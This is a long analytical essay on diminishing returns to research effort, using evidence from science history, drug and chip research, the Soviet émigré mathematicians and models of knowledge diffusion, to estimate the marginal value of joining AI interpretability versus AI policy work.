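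According to the post, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, used an exponent of 0.375 for the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, but assumes logarithmic returns for its own grants by default. An exponent of 0.375 implies that halving the standard would open up about six times as much work. Someone who supervises interpretability researchers could make a similar estimate by asking how many more projects they could find if they accepted ones half as good as those they now choose. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt still preferred the logarithmic model for research breakthroughs but thought a different curve might suit research funding, since there could be an enormous supply of mediocre projects.

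### Young fields and mature ones

The only direct comparison of young and mature fields among these sources is *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001), which Cotton-Barratt cites. It relates the number of first-rate contributors in a field to the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. Under a square-root rule, a field that grows from 100 contributors to 400 goes from 10 first-rate contributors to 20. The paper's data cover mathematics and physics in the nineteenth century.

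Interpretability looks like a young field, since it has grown quickly and its methods are still changing. If the square-root rule applies, its returns exponent is about 0.5. AI policy has also grown very quickly, so the same exponent may apply there. There are 122 interpretability researchers and 489 non-technical workers. With an exponent of 0.5 in both fields, and if they were otherwise equal, the next policy worker would be worth half as much as the next interpretability researcher, compared with a quarter as much under logarithmic returns.

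The evidence for 0.5 is thin, however, because it covers only two disciplines from two centuries ago. As Cotton-Barratt points out, it is also unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress. Wagner-Döbler found that the relationship fluctuated widely, which suggests that science moves in cycles. A young field that has just run out of uses for its main method could have steeper diminishing returns than a mature field that has just found a new one.

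How quickly returns diminish also depends on how output is measured. Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns in mathematics when counting new formulas, theorems and axioms, but slower growth the higher the standard for what counted. If interpretability is useful mainly because researchers can inspect each new model before its release, the volume of competent work matters and returns may diminish slowly. If the field's value depends on a few major insights, the logarithmic rule is a better guide.

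### Steady progress from growing effort

Fields where effort has grown exponentially provide a different kind of evidence. If returns are logarithmic, total output B equals k × ln R plus a constant, where R is effort. When R grows at a steady rate g, ln R rises by g every year, so B rises by k × g every year. Exponentially growing effort should therefore produce discoveries at a constant rate.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reasoned in the opposite direction in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He observed that first-rate discoveries had accumulated linearly while resources for science grew exponentially, and concluded that returns were logarithmic. Rescher attributed this to the limits of scientific instruments, an explanation that Cotton-Barratt thinks applies only in fairly restricted areas. Cotton-Barratt built the many-problem model before finding Rescher's work, so at least the model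 was not based on these data. But the pattern could partly reflect how people count discoveries. If historians tend to choose a similar number of great discoveries from each decade, the total will grow linearly whatever scientists do.

Drug approvals are easier to count. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that pharmaceutical research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell by a factor of five. That number had fallen by a factor of eleven by 2007, then partly recovered. This roughly fits the logarithmic rule, but regulation could produce the same pattern. If regulators demand larger trials, each approval will take more effort even if promising compounds are no harder to find.

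*Pushing the complexity barrier* (Gros, 2012) examines two longer records. In the first, women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by a steady 2.4 years per decade over 170 years, although health spending grew roughly exponentially for at least the last fifty. In the second, of German weather forecasts, the error of one-day forecasts halved about every 10 years and that of seven-day forecasts about every 40, while computing power doubled every year and a half. Defining accuracy as one divided by the error, Gros estimated that it grows in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.15 for one-day forecasts and 0.0375 for seven-day forecasts.

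Those figures correspond to returns exponents of 0.85 and 0.96, so the harder task is closer to logarithmic returns. The estimates attribute all of the improvement to computing, but forecasters also had better models and more data, so the returns to computing alone probably diminish faster. If the pattern holds for research generally, and interpretability is an unusually complex task, an exponent close to 1 is more plausible than one would expect for such a young field.

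### Moore's law and the choice of unit

The best-known evidence concerns computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimated how many researchers this took by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, while the transistor count kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Other ways of adding up the firms' research gave increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

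But someone choosing a career may care about absolute gains. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) recalculated the result assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Productivity per researcher therefore rose about 64,000-fold by this measure, whereas the same data show a steep decline when gains are measured in percentages.

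In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit. They had chosen percentage growth because it underlies long-run improvements in living standards, and they had already conceded in their 2017 paper that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. They added that if exponentially growing research produces only linear progress, exponential growth must be even harder to sustain.

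This reply defends their conclusion about economic growth, but doesn't help someone trying to prevent as much harm as possible. The medical cases are more useful for that purpose, because Bloom and colleagues measured them in years of life saved, which is an absolute gain. For each published clinical trial on cancer, the number of years saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The number of trials is an imperfect measure of effort, though, since researchers may have begun publishing more trials for the same amount of work.

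According to Guzey and colleagues, crop yields grew by roughly the same amount every year. Research effort on corn yields rose between 5-fold and 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, depending on whether crop protection is included, so each researcher added less corn per acre even in absolute terms. Measuring progress in absolute terms therefore reverses the result for chips but not for corn or cancer.

Cotton-Barratt offers a way to reconcile the cases. In manufacturing, breakthroughs often multiply, so two improvements that would each halve the cost of a product together cut it to a quarter, and a constant flow of breakthroughs produces exponential growth. The benefits of new drugs add up instead, so a constant flow of them produces linear growth. In both industries, returns measured in breakthroughs could be logarithmic.

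If we measure the good done by AI safety research in percentage points taken off the risk of a catastrophe, it has a limit, because nobody can remove more than 100 percent of a risk. Absolute gains therefore cannot keep growing exponentially as transistor counts did, so medicine is a better comparison. Absolute returns per unit of medical research fell substantially, but Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling. A young field like AI safety could be in a similar early phase, in which returns are still improving.

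Each of these studies follows a field or an economy through history rather than comparing two fields of different sizes at the same time, so other changes could be responsible for part of the decline. Guzey and colleagues show that four assumptions could turn the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers behind Moore's law into a twofold fall. For example, firms may have shifted their research to other products, and talented engineers may have left for software companies. Even so, they think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

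Economists still disagree about the cause. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US firms for 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending were increasing. Patent growth was about as strongly associated with productivity growth as before, but firms were growing more slowly for other reasons. This is good evidence against a general shortage of patentable ideas, though a patent may be worth less than it used to be. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about the data, which show that a constant amount of research does not produce a constant rate of progress when measured in a particular way.

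### Past work and present crowds

People can make an opportunity scarcer in two ways: by having already taken it, or by competing for it now. Bloom and colleagues separate these in an equation, where A is the level of technology and S the number of researchers:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S.

The constant α sets the overall productivity of research, and the exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. The estimate of β for computer chips is 0.2, which means that each doubling of the transistor count raises the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by about 15 percent. Over some 21 doublings, that compounds to roughly the 18-fold increase. For the US economy as a whole, β is 3.4, so each time productivity doubles, keeping the same growth rate requires more than ten times as many researchers. By this measure, diminishing returns are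 much weaker in chips than in the wider economy, but research productivity in chips still fell far because the industry advanced so quickly.

In this equation, doubling S doubles the growth rate, so a newcomer adds the same amount however many other people are working that year. All the diminishing returns come from past progress. This is a simplification, because people working at the same time can duplicate each other's results. Bloom and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which growth is proportional to S^0.75, and research productivity still fell.

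The number of researchers in a field can be a poor measure of how much work has already been done in it. Suppose one field has had 100 researchers for the last 20 years, while another has doubled every two years until it reached 100. The first has accumulated 2,000 researcher-years of work and the second only about 290. If the fields are otherwise alike and returns are logarithmic, a new researcher adds about seven times as much value in the younger field as in the older one.

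If a field grows by a fraction g each year and now has N people, its total past work is about N ÷ ln(1 + g) researcher-years. At the growth rates from the 2025 count (21 percent for technical safety and 30 percent for non-technical work), interpretability's 122 people would represent about 640 researcher-years and the 489 non-technical workers about 1,860. The fourfold difference in head count shrinks to a threefold difference in past work. However, if interpretability instead grew from five people to 122 in five years, which would be closer to Wiblin's description, it used only about 180 researcher-years, and the non-technical side has done ten times as much. A reliable history of each field would be more useful here than a more precise count of its current workers.

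Past work also affects how long a newcomer's contribution lasts. Cotton-Barratt notes that if one person doesn't solve a problem, somebody else probably will later, so extra research usually helps by bringing progress forward. In a field of 122 equally productive people, an extra year of work by one researcher brings the field forward by 1/122 of a year, or about three days. If the field later doubles in size, it can do the same work in half the time, so the lead shrinks to a day and a half.

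## Duplicated work, keeping up and competition for attention

People who work in the same field at the same time can lower each other's contribution even if good problems never run out. Two teams may do the same project without knowing it, and everyone has to spend time keeping up with everyone else's findings. If the number of jobs, journal pages and attentive readers is fixed, one person's success may also leave less for others. Competition of this last kind has by far the best evidence, because the collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly crowded some fields of mathematics but not others, though this evidence is also the hardest to apply to interpretability.

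### Duplicated work

Suppose a field has 50 equally good projects, and each worker picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. Each of them misses any given project with probability 49/50, or 0.98, so the chance that the next worker lands on an untouched project is

0.98^N.

With five people already at work, the chance that the next worker picks a project nobody has done is about 90 percent. With 122, the number of interpretability researchers in the 2025 count, it is 8.5 percent. If repeating a project is worthless, the next worker adds about 0.9 of a project in the first case and 0.085 in the second. The 122 people have covered about 46 of the 50 projects, or 0.37 each, so the next worker adds less than a quarter of the average.

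No single returns exponent describes this decline, because the exponent at any point is roughly the number of workers per project. With 50 projects, it is 0.1 for five workers, 1 for 50 and about 2.5 for 122. Duplication matters a great deal when people outnumber projects, but hardly at all when there are many more projects than people. If interpretability had 1,000 equally good projects instead of 50, the 123rd researcher would have an 89 percent chance of finding one that nobody had started. Estimating duplication therefore requires counting the worthwhile projects that nobody has started, as well as the people.

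If everyone could see which projects the others had taken, the first 50 workers would each start a new one and the 51st would find none left. A shared list would therefore raise the next worker's value from 0.55 projects to 1 in a field of 30 people, but lower it from 0.085 to zero in a field of 122, where the others would already have taken every project.

But a newcomer can check which projects are taken even if nobody else did. When 122 people choose at random among 50 projects, about four projects are left untouched on average. A newcomer who finds and takes one of these adds a full project, almost twelve times as much as someone who chooses blindly can expect to add.

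Failed attempts often go unpublished, so reading the literature may not be enough to find them. Wu, Li and Evans (2018), in *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction*, describe an earlier analysis of millions of biomedical papers and patents. It found that researchers in mature fields kept returning to ideas that others had tested and found false but never written up. A newcomer to interpretability might learn more about such failures from a few conversations than from a month of reading.

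Sharing results can also make people's work more alike. In a contest that Wu and colleagues discuss, 733 programmers tried to write a better algorithm for comparing genetic sequences. Some could see which code was doing well during the contest, and they converged on the most successful early approaches. Those who worked in secret tried a much wider range. The open group did better, but the problem was relatively simple, and on a harder one early success might be a worse guide to what will eventually work. Sharing early results may therefore increase duplication, even though listing who is working on what reduces it.

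Some duplication is useful, especially where it's hard to tell whether a result is right. Suppose an explanation of a model's behaviour has a 60 percent chance of being correct, and a second, independent team would reach the right verdict on it 80 percent of the time. The chance rises to 86 percent if the second team agrees and falls to 27 percent if it disagrees. A second team that used the same method and made the same mistakes would always agree, so the chance would stay at 60 percent.

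Some evidence suggests that independence matters this much in practice. Evans and colleagues compared 51,292 claims about the effects of drugs on genes with the results of a large automated experiment. Claims were much less likely to hold up if they came from communities where a few scientists had worked on many of the papers, using the same methods and literature.

Counting the value of replication raises the 8.5 percent figure. If an independent second attempt at a project is worth half as much as the first, and later attempts are worth nothing, someone who picks a project at random in a field of 122 is worth 0.19 projects instead of 0.085.

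### Keeping up with other people's results

Even researchers who never duplicate each other's work have to learn what the others have found. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models the time this takes. In the model, N researchers climb an endless ladder of knowledge. Each researcher acts at random moments, once per unit of time on average, and either innovates (climbs one rung) or assimilates (copies a colleague who is higher up). Every rung is equally hard, so the easy problems never run out.

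In the high-information version, everyone knows who is ahead. Researchers on the highest occupied rung innovate, and all the others copy them. Deriving the field's speed from this takes a few steps.

1. One researcher has just reached a new rung. The next person to act is that researcher with probability 1/N, and then the front moves up again. Otherwise somebody else acts and joins the leader.
2. With two people at the front, the chance that the next action moves it is 2/N, then 3/N, and so on.
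3. The chance that the front is still in place after n actions is therefore (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)…(1 − n/N), or roughly e^(−n²/2N). (The same product gives the chance that nobody in a room shares a birthday.)
4. Adding up these chances for every n gives the average number of actions per advance, about √(πN/2).
5. The community performs N actions per unit of time, so the front advances at N ÷ √(πN/2) = √(2N/π) rungs per unit of time.

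A community of 122 people climbs about 8.8 rungs per unit of time, while one about four times as large, with 489 people, climbs only twice as fast, at about 17.6.

The speed is c√N, where c is √(2/π), so the average contribution per researcher is c/√N. The marginal contribution of one more researcher is the derivative of c√N, which is c/(2√N), or half the average. With 122 researchers, the average is 0.072 rungs and the marginal contribution is 0.036. The returns exponent is 0.5 even though the problems in the model never get harder. Nunn and colleagues point out that some of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found could have the same cause.

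The speed also determines how much time researchers spend innovating. Someone innovates only when the front moves, so there are √(2N/π) innovations per unit of time among N actions. The share is

√(2N/π) ÷ N = √(2/(πN)),

or about 7 percent with 122 researchers. In a community of five, the exact figure is 40 percent. (Nunn and colleagues print the share as 2/√(πN). This is 1.4 times as large and seems to be a slip, since it would mean more innovations than steps forward.)

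In the low-information version nobody knows how advanced anyone is, including themselves. Each researcher innovates with probability q, and otherwise picks a colleague at random and copies them if they happen to be ahead. However many researchers join, the speed cannot exceed a ceiling, which is the smallest value that

(q(e^λ − 1) + 1 − q) ÷ λ

takes for any positive λ. The ceiling is highest when q is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72. At that point e^λ equals 2 and the ceiling is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 rungs per unit of time. One person who works alone and innovates all the time climbs one rung per unit of time. An unlimited number of colleagues therefore makes the field at most 44 percent faster than a hermit.

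Marginal value must eventually fall faster than 1/N in this version, because 1/N gives logarithmic returns, which would let the speed grow past its ceiling. According to Nunn and colleagues, the gap between the speed and its ceiling shrinks roughly as 1/(ln N)², which makes marginal value proportional to 1/(N(ln N)³). The returns exponent is therefore slightly above 1. The best division of time also shifts towards copying as the community grows. Two researchers make the fastest progress when they innovate about 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent in a very large community.

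Any other way of choosing when to innovate and whom to copy gives a top speed between those of the two versions. The exponent for a real field could be anywhere from 0.5 to slightly above 1, depending on how easily people can tell who is ahead. Interpretability researchers put most of their results online, so their field should be nearer the fast end. Much policy advice is confidential, so an adviser may not know what others have already told a minister.

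The model probably exaggerates how much time researchers spend keeping up, because in it copying a discovery takes as long as making one, whereas someone can read in an afternoon what took a team a year. If copying took no time, everyone would always be at the front and N researchers would climb N rungs per unit of time, so a newcomer would add as much as anyone else. AI tools that explain new papers well would move a field in this direction.

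Nunn and colleagues acknowledge that a single ladder is also a poor picture of most fields. They think knowledge is more like a tree, with several discoveries branching from each one. If 122 researchers split into ten groups of about 12, each on its own ladder, they would together climb about three times as many rungs as they would on one. The relevant N for a newcomer is therefore the number of people whose work they have to follow, which could be a dozen in a small branch of interpretability.

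### The arrival of Soviet mathematicians

For most of the twentieth century, Soviet and American mathematicians worked almost separately. The Soviet authorities read letters sent abroad and required special permission to publish there, so the two communities developed different interests. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States.

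Borjas and Doran used this event to measure the effects of crowding in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. The 336 émigrés joined 29,392 American mathematicians, an increase of only about 1 percent, but they were unusually productive. From 1992 to 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with seven for the Americans. They were also concentrated in certain fields. They came to write about 12 percent of the papers published in the United States in the ten most typically Soviet fields, but less than 4 percent in the ten most typically American fields.

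Few people had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their specialisms with the émigrés in mind. Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's papers before 1990 matched the spread of Soviet papers across 63 fields. They then compared how output changed after 1992 for Americans with high and low overlap. One of their measures of overlap is a correlation, which is 0 when an American's interests are unrelated to those of Soviet mathematicians and 1 when they match perfectly.

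Moving from zero to 1 on this measure reduced an American's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over 17 years. That is about a third of what the average American published in that time. Hardly anyone had an overlap near 1, though. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest overlap was 0.63, which implies a loss of 1.4 papers. The losses were no smaller ten to fifteen years later, and they remained when Borjas and Doran allowed each field to have its own trend.

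Overlap hurt both the best mathematicians and the most vulnerable. Americans in the top quarter for overlap wrote about a fifth fewer papers in the most-cited tenth than before, while those in the bottom quarter wrote about as many. Perfect overlap raised the chance of stopping publishing in any given year by roughly 50 percent, most strongly among people in the first ten years of their careers. It also made mathematicians 17 percentage points more likely to change institutions. Those who left a department that had hired an émigré tended to move to institutions that published far less.

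Students with an émigré adviser went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3 percent of students had such an adviser, and students whose American advisers had Soviet-style research interests did worse than before. Borjas and Doran estimate that the losses outweighed the gains.

For someone deciding whether to enter a field, the effect on the field's total output matters more than the losses of any one group, because the newcomer's net contribution is their own output minus whatever other people stop producing as a result. Borjas and Doran used each American mathematician's record up to 1991 to predict how many papers they would have written between 1992 and 1999.

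| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The émigrés wrote 371 papers a year, but the Americans wrote 607 fewer than predicted, leaving the total 236 below the prediction. On these figures the émigrés' marginal value, measured in papers, was slightly negative, although a gap of this size could easily be chance. A second estimate for 1992 to 2008 put the total 284 papers a year above the prediction, which could also be chance.

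"No significant increase" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the second estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 326 papers either way. The true change could be anything from a small fall to a rise of about 610. The émigrés were publishing about 433 papers a year in that period, so the longer-run figures are consistent with their adding nothing or with all their papers being extra. The estimate for the 1990s does rule out all their papers being extra, but only if the predictions are sound, and the actual figure for the Americans with the least overlap was 39 percent higher than predicted.

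The newcomers look slightly better on citations, since their papers attracted more than the Americans lost, though again the difference could be due to chance. Neither measure shows which theorems mattered, and Borjas and Doran note that some of the proofs that displaced Americans never wrote might have led to more important ones.

The job market explains much of the result. American mathematics departments that award doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help pay to bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all refused. With so few new posts, an émigré who got a job usually took one that an American would otherwise have had.

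Losses were larger in countries that received more émigrés and in countries whose mathematicians competed more in international journals. This suggests that competition for both jobs and journal space contributed, but the clearest version of the pattern is based on only ten countries.

A fixed number of posts and limited journal space restrict how many people can prove theorems for a living and get others to read them, but don't make the theorems harder to prove. In a field where employers create a new post for each good applicant, most of the losses that Borjas and Doran found need not happen.

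### Movement out of crowded fields

Publication counts may miss changes in a field's productivity, but its researchers may notice them and leave. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2012) used 711,497 papers to track American mathematicians' choice of topics. They classed the ten fields with the most Soviet papers as Soviet-style and the rest as American-style.

Before the Soviet collapse, Americans whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field wrote 30 to 35 percent of their later papers outside those fields. By 2005 the share had risen to about half. Allowing for general trends and differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran estimate that the émigrés' arrival raised the share by about 12 percentage points. There was no matching movement into those fields, although one might have expected it if fresh Soviet ideas had made them more attractive.

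New mathematicians also avoided Soviet-style fields. The share whose first paper was in one of these fields fell from about 33 percent in 1989 to 22 percent in 2007. Part of the decline was a worldwide change of fashion, but the share fell by about 5.5 percentage points more in the United States than elsewhere.

Mathematicians lose something by changing topic, so those who move must expect to lose more by staying. Widespread movement is therefore good evidence that crowding harmed careers. It is much weaker evidence that additional work in those fields had become less valuable to others, because mathematicians choose topics partly for the jobs and recognition they bring. Borjas and Doran say that the outcome may not have been best for mathematics as a whole.

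The most productive 5 percent of mathematicians mostly stayed in their fields. They found it easier than others to change fields, so the difficulty of moving does not explain why they stayed. Borjas and Doran think it more likely that these mathematicians learned enough from the émigrés to make up for the extra competition.

Simple head counts are also misleading because people move between fields. If every ten people who join a field cause three to leave, the field grows by seven. The three who left are still working somewhere, so part of the crowded field's loss is a gain for neighbouring fields.

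### New ideas in large fields

Readers' attention is limited even when jobs are plentiful. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, overloaded readers fall back on work they already know, and new ideas crowd each other out before any can spread.

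Their main measure is disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it builds on. The table shows the share of papers that are disruptive, and the share that are very disruptive (in the top 5 percent of all papers), at three sizes of field. The numbers of papers are calculated from these shares.

| Papers in the field that year | Disruptive share | Disruptive papers | Very disruptive share | Very disruptive papers |
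|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of disruptive papers still rises as a field grows, even though their share falls. A field with 100 times as many papers has about 27 times as many disruptive ones, which corresponds to a returns exponent of only 0.29. Returns diminish faster for very disruptive papers, with an exponent of 0.58 over the whole range and 0.78 between 10,000 and 100,000 papers. Returns also diminished faster at higher standards in Wagner-Döbler's nineteenth-century data.

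The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes more slowly in large fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field and compared the order from one year to the next. The correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In small fields, successful papers typically took about nine years to reach the most-cited 0.1 percent. In the largest fields, the few papers that reached it took less than a year, which suggests that readers there did not discover good work gradually.

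Field age is the main rival explanation. Older fields are usually larger, and they may have settled on a good set of basic ideas for reasons unrelated to size. Chu and Evans tested this for the ranking of the top 50 in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. After adjusting for the year and for lasting differences between subjects, they found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so size still matters, but well over half of the original pattern disappears. They did not make the same adjustment for disruption, so the fall from 49 percent to 13 percent may owe a lot to age.

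Citations are an imperfect measure of progress. If papers in large fields have longer reference lists, they are more likely to cite both a new paper and its predecessors, which makes the new paper look less disruptive, however original it is. A 1976 article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call the field stagnant.

### Newcomers who help

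The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a visiting Soviet mathematician, came from a community that had done a lot of work on such problems. Borjas and Doran tell this story, and they also found that the share of American mathematicians' citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. The émigrés clearly brought useful ideas, but in mathematics most of their competitors lost more than they gained.

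Chemistry provides the best contrary evidence. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. They compared patents by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists, and found that patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Patenting in those fields stayed high into the 1950s, according to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

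The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing, so Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed German chemists had worked before 1933, when the chemists could not have been choosing with America in mind. The increase was still substantial.

The increase came mainly from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, not from greater productivity among the inventors already there. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the one from mathematics, because established researchers gained little on average in both cases, but chemistry could expand. The new researchers would presumably have invented something elsewhere, so the gain to invention as a whole was probably smaller than 31 percent.

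Whether a newcomer helps a colleague seems to depend on whether they work together. Americans who wrote papers with a Soviet émigré avoided the fall in highly cited work seen among others with similar interests, but they did not produce more of it either. Only 666 Americans wrote such papers, and they may already have been unusually able. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran studied mathematicians who stayed in the Soviet Union. They again found competition among people working on the same ideas, but benefits from direct collaboration with very good researchers.

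Studies of scientists who lost colleagues support the same conclusion. When a star scientist dies, their co-authors become less productive. But when Nazi Germany drove out its leading scientists, the colleagues who stayed in their departments were no less productive afterwards, though the expelled scientists' doctoral students did worse.

All of these newcomers and lost colleagues were exceptional scientists, so an average recruit to interpretability will probably help or hinder other researchers less than they did. Recruits are most likely to help others if they bring something the field lacks, as Reshetikhin did. For example, a neuroscientist who knows why a method for studying brains gave misleading results could keep several interpretability teams from repeating the mistake. A recruit who came through the same fellowship as the existing researchers is more likely to compete with them.

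### How crowded interpretability is by comparison

Interpretability is small next to any of these fields. The 29,392 American mathematicians average about 470 for each of the 63 fields, not counting anyone abroad. Estimates for interpretability worldwide range from 122 people to a few hundred. The three leading machine-learning conferences accepted about 210 interpretability papers in 2025, if the topic's share of their safety papers was the same as in other years. Even if several times as many papers appeared elsewhere, the field would be near the top row of the disruption table, where about half of papers are disruptive.

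Between 1,000 and 10,000 papers a year, the returns exponent is 0.26 for disruptive papers and 0.39 for very disruptive ones. If interpretability followed the same pattern as it grew, competition for attention would lower a newcomer's value much less than logarithmic returns imply. But the field's boundary is uncertain here too, because interpretability researchers also want the attention of the engineers who build AI models, and those engineers have all of machine learning to read. Competition for their attention is intense, but one more interpretability researcher hardly adds to it, and an AI policy researcher who hopes to influence the same engineers faces it as well.

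Competition for jobs is a more serious concern. The Soviet émigré mathematicians damaged careers so much because they arrived when departments were barely growing. Technical AI safety has grown quickly because companies and funders kept creating jobs. As long as this continues, the chemists' case is a better guide to what more researchers would do to the field than the mathematicians' case.

The number of posts may stop rising. If it does, and research fellowships keep training people at the present rate, interpretability will look much more like American mathematics in 1992. A newcomer who got a post would then mostly be doing work that another fellow would have done, so their marginal value would be the difference between their work and the other fellow's.

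## When the first workers achieve little

In some kinds of work, one person alone achieves very little, and each of the next few adds more than the one before. Economists call this increasing returns. The case for hiring the first policy specialist assumes the opposite, that a field's first worker adds more than later ones. When returns are increasing, the returns exponent e is negative. If e were −1, the tenth worker would add ten times as much as the first.

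### Set-up costs, learning and specialisation

*A cause can be too neglected*, a forum post about animal welfare, describes how its writer changed their mind about three problems that almost nobody works on: baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes. The writer had thought the lack of competition was an advantage, but came to believe that anyone who started there would have to build knowledge from nothing, with no mentors and only beginners for colleagues, and raise money for a problem donors had never heard of.

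Our applicant could also lose time to set-up. Suppose the first AI specialist in a legislator's office spends a year finding out who makes which decisions, and then does 10 units of good a year. Over two years that comes to 10 units. A second specialist who learns the same things from the first in three months has 21 productive months left and does 17.5 units, or 75 percent more. The percentage gap shrinks the longer they stay. Over ten years, the first specialist does 90 units and the second 97.5, only 8 percent more. Someone who expects to leave after one or two years should therefore worry much more about set-up time than someone planning a career.

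How much the first worker in a field has to learn also depends on what they can borrow from others. A reader of the post thought baitfish campaigners could use methods from the rest of animal welfare. The writer agreed about lobbying legislators but doubted that campaigns against companies would work, because such campaigns depend on well-known brands whose customers care about animals. The first AI specialist in a Washington office can borrow a great deal from the hundreds of people who already work on AI policy in the city. The first specialist in a country with no such community can use the Washington group's research, but has to find out alone how that country's ministries work.

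Specialisation is another source of increasing returns. Suppose each amendment to a bill has a technical half and a legal half, and a person takes two weeks to do the half they are trained for and six weeks to do the other. An engineer working alone finishes six amendments in 48 weeks. If a lawyer does the legal halves, the two of them finish 24 in the same time, so the lawyer adds 18, three times what the engineer finished alone.

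*Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, points out that a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone can tell which of its opportunities are easy. It adds that a new organisation may have to produce reliable results to justify its existence, while an established one can take on projects that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded.

Most of these effects should fade once a field has a few dozen people. Interpretability, with at least 122 people, has presumably finished its set-up work, and so has AI policy as a whole. The effects matter mainly for a single office, a new country or a very narrow research question, which are also the cases where the 1/N rule most favors newcomers.

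### Goals that pay only when complete

Some work has no value until it is finished. If a bill needs 51 votes out of 100, persuading 50 legislators does not change the law. *Against neglectedness* calls such cases "clustered value problems" and gives vaccines and the elimination of an infectious disease as examples. It argues that diminishing returns hardly matter for them, since somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour of necessary work contributes equally to the result. That is reasonable if the work will be finished, but if it stops halfway, none of those hours achieve anything.

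Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, explain how such goals can mislead people who judge work by its results so far. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Côté and Steuwer say its charity evaluators practise "myopic marginalism", which means looking at what past donations achieved and predicting that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one.

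In their example, a farmer called Mnemosyne has to move a lump of hardened magma that is too heavy for one person but not for two. She can't move it alone, but when her wife, Scathach, joins her, they move it together. Scathach's marginal product is one lump and Mnemosyne's is zero, although they are equally strong and both were needed. Now suppose Mnemosyne has many lumps and hires workers to move them. If she judged the next worker by the first, she would expect no worker to achieve anything, so she would hire nobody.

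Extending the example shows that the method can both underestimate and overestimate what the next worker will add. One worker moves nothing, two move one lump at a time, three still move one, and four move two. The workers' marginal products are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so someone who always expects the next worker to add what the last one did will be wrong every time. To decide how many people to hire, Mnemosyne has to compare whole teams of different sizes.

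A threshold is easy to correct for if people know where it is. Côté and Steuwer give the example of a water treatment plant, which cleans no water until someone has paid to build it, and then cleans about the same amount for each extra day of wages. A donor who knows the cost of construction can include it in the calculation. The threshold for changing a social custom is harder to locate. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China because a family that gave it up alone would have harmed its daughter's chances of marriage. Once a large enough minority had stopped, it disappeared within a generation. The first families to stop were worse off for it, and nobody could have known in advance how many would be enough.

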